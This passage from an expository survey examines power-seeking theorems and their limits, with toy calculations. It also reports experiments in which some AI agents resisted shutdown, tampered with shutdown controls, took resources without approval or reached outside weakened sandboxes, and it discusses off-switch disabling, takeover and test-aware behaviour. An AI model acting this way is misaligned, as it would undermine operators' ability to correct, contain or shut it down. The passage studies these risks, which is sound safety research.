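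Even if avoiding shutdown is optimal for the reward function used in training, the trained agent will not necessarily avoid shutdown, especially in situations unlike its training. The 2021 theorems cover only what is optimal. Mainly for this reason, Turner dismissed his early results as practically irrelevant to alignment in his May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He added that his later paper with Tadepalli treated reward functions more realistically.

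Turner has a better opinion of that paper because it considers learned policies as well as optimal ones, and he thinks it has some chance of applying to realistic agents. The training criterion requires only that changing the rewards changes behaviour in the right way, regardless of the network's goals. He also thinks the theorems are informative about agents that choose plans by their consequences, such as how many diamonds a plan would produce. Even so, he has written that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on this work and sometimes fantasises about retracting one or both papers.

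### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent learns some reward function that fits its behaviour in training, not necessarily the one its designers used. They ask what the agent will do in a new situation.

The argument divides the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

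Now the agent enters an unfamiliar state, where one action shuts it down and the others let it continue. In this model, the agent collects the shutdown state's reward $r_{\text{off}}$ once and then receives nothing more. This differs from the two-room environment, where a shut-down agent collects its reward forever. The agent could instead go to some recurrent state, meaning one that it can return to indefinitely, with reward $r_{\text{on}}$. Following a policy that reaches this state and keeps returning to it, the agent's discounted number of visits is

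$$V=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf 1(s_t=\text{the recurrent state})\Big],$$

which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose that $\gamma$ is high enough to make $V$ greater than 1, that no reward is negative, and that shutting down is strictly better than continuing. Then $r_{\text{off}}>V r_{\text{on}}$. After a swap of the two rewards, continuing is worth at least $V r_{\text{off}}$ and shutting down is worth $r_{\text{on}}$. Since

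$$V r_{\text{off}}\ >\ r_{\text{off}}\ >\ V r_{\text{on}}\ \geq\ r_{\text{on}},$$

the agent now prefers to continue.

The swap affects only states that the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is also compatible with training. If $n$ recurrent states have $V>1$, there are $n$ such swaps. Avoiding shutdown is then at least as good as shutting down under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals in every orbit.

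The guarantee depends on the discount rate $\gamma$. Suppose the new area is a corridor with 40 places, one step apart, where the agent can stop for good. For the place it reaches at step $k$, $V=\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $V$ is above 1 for the nearest 22 places, so the guarantee is 22/23, or about 96%. With $\gamma=0.99$, $V$ is above 1 for all 40 places, so the guarantee is 40/41, or about 98%.

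### The theorem's assumptions

To simplify, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the environment is finite, rewards are not negative, and the discount rate is high. Finally, they assume that the agent cannot return from the new state to any state it visited in training, so its situation has changed a great deal.

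Ruling out negative rewards matters because they can make shutdown the better choice. Suppose that every reward is between −2 and −1, and that the agent could start resting in a recurrent state at the next step. With $\gamma=0.9$, resting there is worth at most −10, while shutting down is worth at least −2, so every reshuffling of these rewards favours shutdown. In the two-room environment, subtracting the same amount from every reward would make no difference, because the agent would lose as much by shutting down as by staying on. In this example, the agent stops receiving negative rewards after it shuts down.

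The proof also needs a condition about movement in the other direction. Suppose that in training the agent stayed in a room worth 1 per step and never opened a door to the new area. Beyond the door, it could shut down for a single reward of 5 or rest in a recurrent state worth 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, staying in the room is worth 9 and going through the door to shut down is worth about 4, so the training behaviour is optimal. After the swap of the rewards for shutting down and resting, going through the door to rest is worth 40.5. Under this new goal the agent should have opened the door, so the goal is incompatible with its training behaviour. This cannot happen if the agent could not have entered the new area during training, for example because the area belongs to a different level of the game.

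Another objection, from an online discussion of these results, is that the guarantee depends on the ratio of recurrent states to terminal ones. The theorem allows many recurrent states but only one shutdown state. If the agent could choose among 1,000 shutdown states and one recurrent state, then of the 1,001 goals that reward just one of these states, 1,000 would favour shutting down. Adding terminal states the agent cannot reach would not have this effect, because the original swaps would still work, although the critic suspected otherwise.

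Even with 1,000 reachable shutdown states, most agents might still avoid them. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $\gamma=0.99$, resting is worth 100 times the reward of the resting place. Shutting down is then better only if that reward is below about 0.01, which has about a 1% chance of happening. The number of shutdown states hardly matters here because each gives its reward only once.

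### Whether training picks goals evenly

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the theorem and isolates the premise that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal performance in training. As with beliefs about permuted goals, a weaker premise is enough, namely that the probability of learning a goal does not change when the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent states are swapped. But networks have inductive biases, which make them more likely to learn some solutions than others that fit the training data equally well, and these biases may make a goal more or less likely to be learned than its swapped version.

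Turner bases his objection to an even spread on a network that he and colleagues studied, which controlled a mouse in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner. Turner predicted that in new mazes the mouse would tend to head for that corner and seek cheese more strongly once there, and he reports that it did. This would have been extremely unlikely if training had picked evenly from all the compatible goals, because almost none of them assign special value to cheese or to that corner in new mazes.

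Krakovna replied that the compatible set isn't meant to predict every aspect of how a network will generalise. In her view, one can predict that an agent will avoid shutdown without knowing which goal it has learned. This is right if the network's biases are unrelated to whether a goal favours shutdown. But if agents tend to pursue whatever resembles the things that earned reward in training, the result depends on what the shutdown option looks like. For example, an agent trained to collect red objects might seek out a red off switch.

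The two also disagreed about whether trained networks have goals in the sense the theorem requires. Turner doubts that a network represents a reward function internally and maximises it. Another participant answered that the theorem needs only behaviour that is optimal for some reward function, whether or not the network represents one. Turner accepted that such a function can nearly always be found after the agent has acted, but said this does not help predict what the agent will do. Krakovna said she did not intend the result to apply to language models. Fine-tuning these models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the theorem does not include such a penalty.

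More recent experiments support both sides on different points. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents on objects unlike those they had learned to pursue. The agents' preferences were approximately coherent, although nothing in the training objective required this, which makes it more reasonable to describe such agents as having goals. But the agents picked up some features of their training goal more readily than others. When training had two stages, values from the first persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward. If the goals in the two stages shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change what the agent ended up valuing.

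These results make it doubtful that the probabilities are the same before and after a swap, but they don't show which is higher. In the earlier bound on the odds, $k$ may be large for some swaps and below 1 for others.

Designers may unintentionally make goals that favour power more likely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they see as a means to it. A designer who thinks an agent needs money for its task might reward it for having money, and the agent might learn to value money itself. On the other hand, Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power even when it would serve their other goals. Without any information about an agent's values, he finds it natural to treat such an aversion as no more likely than an attraction to power. Training that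 successfully discouraged power-seeking would make the aversion more likely.

It is also unclear what an even spread would be. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers infer reward functions from behaviour, and many functions usually fit equally well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) constructs probability distributions over the compatible functions for a given environment, and proves that these can favour some policies over others in another environment. The two environments in the proof differ only in their discount rates. So even a distribution designed to be neutral in training may favour some behaviour when the agent is deployed.

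### When the new situation is only slightly different

Krakovna and Kramar's agent ends up in a setting that shares no states with its training. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, study smaller changes. They ask whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment will still not resist it in a slightly different one. Shutting down means entering one of a set of safe states that the agent can never leave.

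One of their results concerns agents whose reward function is known. Suppose that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value reaches a safe state in fewer than $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of optimal does so in fewer than $N+1$ steps, unless it "plays dead". Environments are similar in this sense if their states have nearly the same rewards and lead to nearly the same futures.

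An agent plays dead if it goes to a state that closely resembles a safe one but that it can leave. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step it works and 0 once it is shut down, so it shuts down at once. If we add a state that has an exit and gives a reward of 0.001 per step, the best policy is to go there and stay, so the agent never shuts down. The same is true for any reward above zero, so an arbitrarily small change to the environment can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

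The other result covers policies that need not maximise any reward, including language models. Gunter and colleagues treat the model as the policy, the tokens it can produce as actions, and numerical representations of its input, plus some further information, as states. A small change to the input can change the model's output probabilities only by a limited amount, so they can bound how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as conditions move away from those of testing.

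Both results require an agent already known to be safe in the original setting. The result about near-optimal policies also requires knowing which reward function the agent pursues, so it does not rule out cases like CoinRun, where the agent learned a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The definition of safety only requires the agent to shut down eventually, so an agent can resist for a while and still meet it.

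## Comparing the prediction with tests of AI models

A direct test of the argument would train new agents on each of several reshuffled versions of a reward function, keeping the environment and training method fixed, and count how many versions produce agents that keep their options open. Turner thinks researchers could do this in simulated environments. They couldn't try every reward function, but a varied sample would show whether changing the reward redirects the trained agents.

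The two-room environment would suit such a test. With the negative rewards counted earlier, from −1 down to −128, avoiding shutdown is best on average for three-quarters of the reshufflings. A random sample of 100 reshufflings would be enough to check this. If training reliably finds the best long-run behaviour, between 66 and 84 of them will usually produce agents that avoid shutdown. Each reshuffling needs several training runs, because chance affects what each agent learns.

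A high count could occur even if the rewards had no effect on what the agents did. Suppose a training method ignored the rewards and left each agent at random in one of the four states where it can stay permanently. Three agents in four would avoid shutdown under every reshuffling, so all 100 reshufflings would count in favour of avoiding it. The experimenter must therefore also take the reward functions that lead to shutdown, swap shutdown's reward with that of another of the four states, and train again. If the new agents still shut down, the training retargetability criterion fails for that swap.

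The environment may not need to be perfectly symmetrical. If agents train only on the first 50 steps of an episode, an asymmetry at step 60 cannot affect what they learn. Turner also expects that experimenters can ignore random events that agents almost never meet in training. The 1% chance of slipping that broke the copy in the two-room environment would still matter, because an agent would slip many times during training.

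Turner's prediction for Minecraft offers a way to test whether the tendency to seek power grows with ability. Designers would reward agents for ending up in particular areas of the map, anywhere within a million blocks of the start. Poorly trained agents should wander near the start wherever the reward is. Better-trained agents should learn to travel fast under most versions of the reward, because most areas are far away. They might tame a horse, for example, or go through the Nether, where each block travelled counts for eight in the ordinary world.

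### A learner whose results can be calculated

Turner calculated the result of the whole experiment for a very small learner without running it. The agent can go up to candy, right to chocolate or down to a hug, and each move ends the episode. One of the three endings is worth 1 and the others 0. The agent uses Q-learning, which here works just like the earlier learner with five moves, and all its estimates start at −100.

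The first move is a random choice, so it misses the rewarded ending with probability 2/3. On each of the next 99 tries, the agent explores with probability $\varepsilon$, and half of the time this takes it to the rewarded ending. It therefore never finds the reward with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{99},$$

in which case it is equally likely to settle on either of the other two moves.

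| Exploration rate $\varepsilon$ | Settles on the rewarded move | Settles on each other move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 59.4% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 0.2% |

The three possible reward functions form one orbit. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or 0.1, the agent is more likely to go down than to go up or right if the hug is rewarded, and more likely to go up or right than down under the other two reward functions. This is the two-to-one majority that the theorem guarantees.

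With $\varepsilon$ below about 0.006, the agent learns so badly that it is more likely to go up or right even when the hug has the reward, so it favours the larger set under all three reward functions. A worse learner can therefore favour the larger set under more reward functions, even though the average chance of going up or right is two-thirds for every $\varepsilon$. Only the probabilities for each reward function show how well the agent responds to reward.

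This example confirms the counting argument for a real learning algorithm, but the task has only three moves and requires no planning. Each move leads straight to an ending, so none of them keeps options open. The larger set is any two of the three moves.

### Shortcuts in office tasks

Experiments on language models address a different question. Researchers usually give a finished model a task and record whether it breaks a rule, gathers resources or interferes with a shutdown. In one of the most carefully controlled experiments, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models as agents that could run commands and edit files on a simulated work computer.

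They wrote seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on a tight budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to finish some analyses before its machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 attempts in all.

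The models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. The eight versions had 210 attempts each:

| Version of the task | Attempts that took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, critical and with existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
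| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions that permit the shortcut differ only in whether it helps with the task. Models attempted it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. This is good evidence that the models take such actions partly because the actions are useful, not only because they are available. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference.

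When the shortcut was the only way to finish, the models still did not take it in 173 of 210 attempts. An agent that cared only about completing the task, and knew how to use the shortcut, would have taken it every time. Some models may not have worked out how, because this version also tests the ability to get around the block, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out. But others plainly chose not to take it. When the cloud budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

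Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The other six models each took it in 6.5% of attempts or fewer.

These rates do not measure POWER. An agent that moves credits to cover a shortfall may spend them at once and have no more options than before. An agent that asks for more time on its machine is trying to stay on, but the benchmark does not count this because asking is part of the official procedure. If most goals favour keeping options open, some of the effect should appear as such permitted requests.

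### Did the goals vary enough?

The seven tasks do not resemble an orbit, because each has its own environment, so the goal and the available options change together. The eight versions vary the rules, stakes and routes, but not the outcome the agent is supposed to bring about. No version rewards the agent for letting the machine shut down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues themselves say that showing that an action is useful for a task does not establish that agents with different final goals would converge on it.

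Other tests have similar gaps. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) examines saved versions of the language model OLMo-3. Its tasks include organising a climate conference and managing a three-person team. A second model scores each answer between 0 and 1 for unrequested aims such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. The situation changes along with the goal, and the test scores written answers instead of counting choices between two sets of options.

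In a shutdown test described in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), models working through maths problems were instructed midway to shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, later analysis attributed much of this resistance to ambiguous instructions. A model that thinks its users want all the problems solved may keep working for that reason, whatever it would do under a different goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* concludes that substantially more experimental evidence is needed to support the expectation of catastrophic difficulty with shutdown.

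Researchers could easily test a real orbit by putting the goal in the prompt. Suppose a machine is due to shut down and has four possible end states, one with the machine off and three that require it to stay on. The prompt could assign 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to these states in each of the 24 possible ways. An agent that maximises points would let the machine shut down in six cases and keep it on in 18. A model that always respected the shutdown schedule would let it shut down in all 24, so it would fail the test for retargetability.

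The theorem would cover this experiment, because the input that steers the choice can be a prompt as well as a reward function. But the decision rule would then be the trained model, so the experiment would not show whether most training rewards produce agents that avoid shutdown. To test that, researchers would have to train a separate set of agents for each arrangement of the rewards, which is easy for small networks but very expensive for frontier models.

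### Similar options and very different rates

More recent models differ even more in tests of whether agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can use. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes for these tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

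If the scenarios offered all three models similar options, then $n$ in the earlier bound $n/k$ was the same for every model, and the number of options cannot explain a thirteenfold difference.

Lost ability is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The company's own account, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), also finds that recent Claude models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but are much less likely than earlier models to then misuse what they find there. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the misuse rates. Over more than 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside resources without reasonable authorisation in 25.8%, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in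 0.6% to 1.6%.

Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Its researchers think that examples used in training, and reinforcement learning in environments that teach models to respect boundaries, may both have helped. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68% to 96% when Anthropic described the sandbox and its limits in the prompt and told the models to stop and report if they lacked permission, even though the openings in the sandboxes remained.

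None of this contradicts the theorems, which do not predict that every model will use whatever options it has. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 were trained differently, but not by permuting a shared reward function, so comparing them reveals little about the majority within an orbit. The spread in results does count against a simple forecast that an agent will leave its sandbox because it could do more outside. It also supports Thorstad's view that an agent's actual values matter more than the number of alternatives to them.

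The 25.8% rate for Mythos 5 is evidence about how often a developer's training fails to produce the intended behaviour, which cannot be determined by counting goals. It is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its products.

### Models that recognise the test

The low rates might be misleading if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' written responses and available summaries of their reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 attempts. The model did not take the shortcut in ten of those cases. But this search would miss any suspicion that a model did not express.

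Anthropic also looks for such suspicions inside its models, using tools that interpret their internal activity. In its automated behaviour audits, awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

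Test awareness alone could explain the improvement in the sandbox tests, to a rate of 3.1%, if Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in about 92% of scenarios. This rough estimate assumes that it never used anything from outside when it recognised a test, and otherwise did so as often as Mythos 5, in 39% of scenarios. If it recognised the test in only 43% of scenarios, the rate would be about 22%. But the 43% figure comes from a different set of tests and leaves out cases where the model was suspicious without any visible effect on its choices, so it does not rule out this explanation. A better check would be to make the same scenarios more or less obviously artificial and see whether the rate changes.

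## Moving from open options to power over people

An agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase, which tends not to break the vase straight away because doing so would leave it with fewer options. Most people would welcome that tendency. The argument that it is dangerous depends on several further claims, and the later ones lack support.

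| Claim about the action | What Turner and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| It keeps options open | Proof that such actions tend to be optimal, given the right symmetry |
| It raises the agent's POWER | Proof for most distributions over goals, under similar conditions |
| It avoids shutdown | Proof for average-optimal agents, if shutdown is a terminal state and the agent can stay permanently somewhere else |
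| It gains resources | Conjecture |
| It disempowers people | Conjecture |

The last two rows come from a single sentence in the 2021 paper. In it, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results and conjecture that optimal agents with a discount rate close to 1 will usually try to become more powerful "by accumulating resources—to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

The states in their model are only labelled points, so nothing in it counts as a resource. To prove the first half of the conjecture, someone would have to define resources and show that an agent with more of them has a copy of the options of an agent with fewer. That would show that resources bring POWER, but not that most goals favour gathering them. Gathering resources takes time, and a move that raises POWER can be a detour for most goals, as in the earlier example of going north or north-east.

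POWER measures one agent's position and leaves out everyone else's, so it cannot by itself support the step from open options to power over people. Suppose a robot can settle in either of two rooms and a person in any of three, without getting in each other's way. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the robot's POWER is 2/3 and the person's is 3/4. The robot could raise its POWER to 3/4 by either copying or stealing the person's key to the third room. Stealing the key would lower the person's POWER to 2/3 and copying it would not, but a theorem about the robot's options does not distinguish the two actions.

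### Wanting power and wanting all of it

Thorstad distinguishes what would help with many goals from what agents will actually pursue. An argument for catastrophe also needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want some power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because people would expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

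An optimal agent does whatever best serves its goal, so the first gap is small for such agents. The theorems do not help close the second gap, because they compare how many goals favour each of two sets of options. A goal that favours staying switched on counts once, whether the agent wants to finish a delivery or take over a continent. Thorstad adds that an agent can seek POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

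*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older result that deals directly with resources, from a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and a superintelligent agent moves resources between them to try to maximise their total utility. The agent loses no utility by draining a region it is indifferent to, and it strictly prefers to do so if the resources would produce more utility elsewhere.

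If people live in one of the regions, this is much closer to the feared outcome than anything in the two-room environment. But the result depends on how much the agent values that region compared with what it could do with the resources. Thorstad says that a premise about such trade-offs might establish catastrophe if it were true, but that instrumental convergence would then contribute little to the argument.

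### Which premise the shutdown result supports

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues argue for the wrong premise. In Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe, people build powerful misaligned systems, some of these seek power over humans, and the problem grows until humanity has lost control entirely. The second step is the disputed one, but Thorstad says the shutdown result most naturally supports a later step. If an agent were already pursuing aims that would disempower humanity, it would probably resist being switched off. This counters the claim that we could just unplug it, but gives no reason to expect the agent to have such aims.

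Resisting shutdown can itself be a way of taking control from people, though usually only to a limited extent. The shutdown result covers most reshufflings of every goal, including harmless goals. An agent whose only goal is to count sheep would still tend to avoid shutdown, and if people tried to switch it off, it could stay on only by taking away some of their control over it.

Nobody in the two-room environment is trying to switch the agent off. Shutdown is a move the agent can make, and it avoids shutdown by going somewhere else. Turner and colleagues go further, writing that average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. Whether that follows depends on what the people with the switch would do.

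Suppose a machine can end up in 100 states, one of which is being off, and its goal gives each a different value. It can disable its off switch without losing any value. If its operators will try to switch it off whatever it does, it must disable the switch to reach any of the other 99 states, and 99% of the reshuffled goals make this worthwhile. But suppose the operators would switch it off only if it pursued one of 40 states they object to. Disabling the switch then helps only if one of those 40 is the best state, which is true for 40% of the reshuffled goals. For the other 60%, the machine gains nothing by disabling the switch, and even a slight loss from doing so would be a reason to leave it alone.

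### Desires drawn at random

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), starts from ignorance about a superintelligent agent's desires and asks what we could still predict. He represents desires by a function $D$ that gives each possible world $W$ a number, and treats these numbers as random. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and each is independent of the others. The agent then chooses whichever act has the highest expected utility,

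$$\sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W),$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of world $W$ if the agent performs act $A$.

In a single choice between two acts, neither is more likely to be preferred, even if one brings a fortune and the other a quart of milk. Gallow finds biases only when there are more than two acts or further choices.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the values are also normally distributed with equal spread, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to

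$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is 1 for an act with a certain result and about 0.71 for an even gamble, because averaging two values pulls them towards the middle. An act whose value varies more is more often the best available and more often the worst. With two certain acts and one even gamble, all leading to different worlds, each certain act is best about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%.

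The second bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. Even if it cares whether its desires change, two of the three possible results require keeping them. If the values it assigns to the three results have the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the wider idea behind this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

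The third bias, the familiar one, favours choices that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, a new prize is offered each day and the game ends when the agent takes one. With five prizes whose values have the same distribution, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. It is equally likely to prefer either of any two prizes, but four of the five plans begin with waiting. Gallow's result therefore agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which also apply to independent and identically distributed rewards.

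He doesn't think any of this makes catastrophe the default outcome. A future without people might contain fewer choices, because other agents constantly create new decisions for us. Getting rid of people might also leave a lot to chance, since their response is hard to predict.

A bias towards choices that *allow* more choices can favour risking death over staying safe. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most two rounds, and each way the game can end has an independent, normally distributed value. An agent that settles on the best plan at the start chooses roulette in the first round about 64% of the time. Its desires are drawn at random, so they need not include a dislike of dying. The result seems absurd because we normally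 assume that agents dislike dying.

The first and third biases can favour opposite choices. Replying to critics, Gallow said he had no idea which would be stronger in a realistic decision. Cases where the agent usually prefers the smaller set are easy to construct. For example, one move might offer two certain outcomes and another might offer three plans. Each plan is spread evenly over so many outcomes that it is worth almost exactly the average. The agent takes the first move unless both certain outcomes are worse than average, so it prefers the smaller set about three-quarters of the time. The theorems don't contradict this, because a certain outcome has no copy among such plans.

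The model's weakest assumption is probably that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values another. An agent that wants diamonds values all worlds with many diamonds, and most of those worlds may require the same mines and machines. Accounting for this pattern could make gathering resources more common than Gallow finds. Other patterns would make it less common. If an agent only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources just delays the delivery.

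### Why some positions cannot be ranked

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that agents would seek power by default. He models a situation as a decision tree and defines an agent's power as the set of lotteries over final outcomes it can bring about. One position gives at least as much power as another if it offers every lottery the other does. If it also offers lotteries the other doesn't, an agent with a randomly drawn utility function is more likely to choose it.

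The result is stronger if the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can improve on any lottery it had before. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others then prefers the larger set, and would accept some risk to get it.

This covers several of the usual examples, with some idealisation. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and a living agent could presumably bring about the same one by doing nothing. An agent can always ignore free information. Money, energy and computing power may extend the set of lotteries an agent can bring about in every direction, if they help with every goal.

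Few real choices are this simple, because most close off some options. Tarsney therefore also allows relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do. If one position offers a relabelled version of everything a second position offers, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first as the second. The agent is more likely to choose the first if the relabelled set lies inside the first position's set without touching its boundary.

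Even with relabelling, no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses two positions, which are easiest to follow with three outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other two then have probability 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each. Let the best outcome be worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one $m$. The first position is worth $(1+m)/2$ and the second $(3+m)/5$, so the first is better exactly when

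$$m>\tfrac13.$$

An agent that is easy to please, with $m$ near 1, mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please, with $m$ near 0, wants the best chance of getting its favourite. Reshuffling the outcomes doesn't change which position an agent prefers, because both positions treat the outcomes alike and every goal in an orbit has the same $m$. All the goals in some orbits therefore favour one position, and all the goals in others favour the other, so neither position has more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice.

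The difficulty disappears with absolute power, which lets an agent bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could serve any agent's goal better. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the convergence claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining that much power. It may be much less predictive in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for such power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

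An agent that wants absolute power still may not try to get it. Suppose it can either take the middle outcome for certain or try for absolute power, succeeding with probability $p$ and otherwise getting the worst outcome. The attempt is worth $p$ and the middle outcome is worth $m$, so the agent makes the attempt only if $p>m$. An easy-to-please agent with $m=0.9$ needs a better than 90% chance of success, while a hard-to-please one with $m=0.1$ needs only better than 10%.

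### If most outcomes need great power

Defenders can best reply by appealing to the number of options that power provides. Turner and colleagues think the incentive to seek power is probably stronger in more complex environments, because there are many ways for seeking it to be the best course and only a few for it not to be. An agent that controlled most of the world's matter and energy could presumably arrange them in vastly more ways than one that left people in charge. If these arrangements contain a million copies of everything the agent could otherwise do, at most about one reshuffled goal in a million strictly favours leaving people in charge. Thorstad's objection about permuted values still applies, but $k$ in the earlier bound would have to be enormous to cancel such a majority.

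The copies exist only if the agent can reliably take control. If people might stop it, its options are lotteries that include failure, and an outcome that is certain has no copy among them. Tarsney says the most interesting calculation would be how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it worse off. He leaves this for future work because the answer depends on the distribution of goals, but a toy version shows how much the answer varies with that distribution.

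Suppose an agent can either leave people in charge and choose among ten outcomes, or try to take control. If it succeeds, it can choose among 10,000 other outcomes. If it fails, people shut it down. The value of each outcome, including shutdown, is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Chance of success | Goals for which the attempt is better |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 90% | 62% |
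| 50% | 18% |

Replacing the 10,000 outcomes with a billion hardly changes these figures, because the best of 10,000 is already worth nearly 1. The best of the ten safe outcomes is worth 0.91 on average, so having more outcomes to choose from can add only about 0.09.

Suppose instead that each goal gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. The attempt is better for at least 99.9% of these goals, however small its chance of success, because the ten safe outcomes are all worth 0 under almost all of them. So the reply depends on agents valuing very few outcomes, as well as on the number of outcomes. It also doesn't establish what the agent does with control. In some of the 10,000 outcomes, it might cure diseases and then hand control back.

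### Putting other people into the model

Tarsney points out that power, as he defines it, need not be scarce. If some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would all accept anything one of them suggested, then each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous once agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves the exact conditions open.

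Jacob Stavrianos and Turner took a first step by extending the definition of POWER to several players in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). The follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports that this project proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The project also produced a partial result that POWER is not scarce, in the relevant sense, when all players receive the same payoff. The follow-up hypothesises a general relationship between how well agents' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

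If so, the last step of the argument needs information that the earlier steps did not. We can show that an agent tends to keep its options open even if we don't know its goal. To tell whether this leaves people worse off, we have to know how far that goal conflicts with theirs. Reshuffled goals would seldom match what people want or be exactly opposed to it, so neither special case settles the matter.

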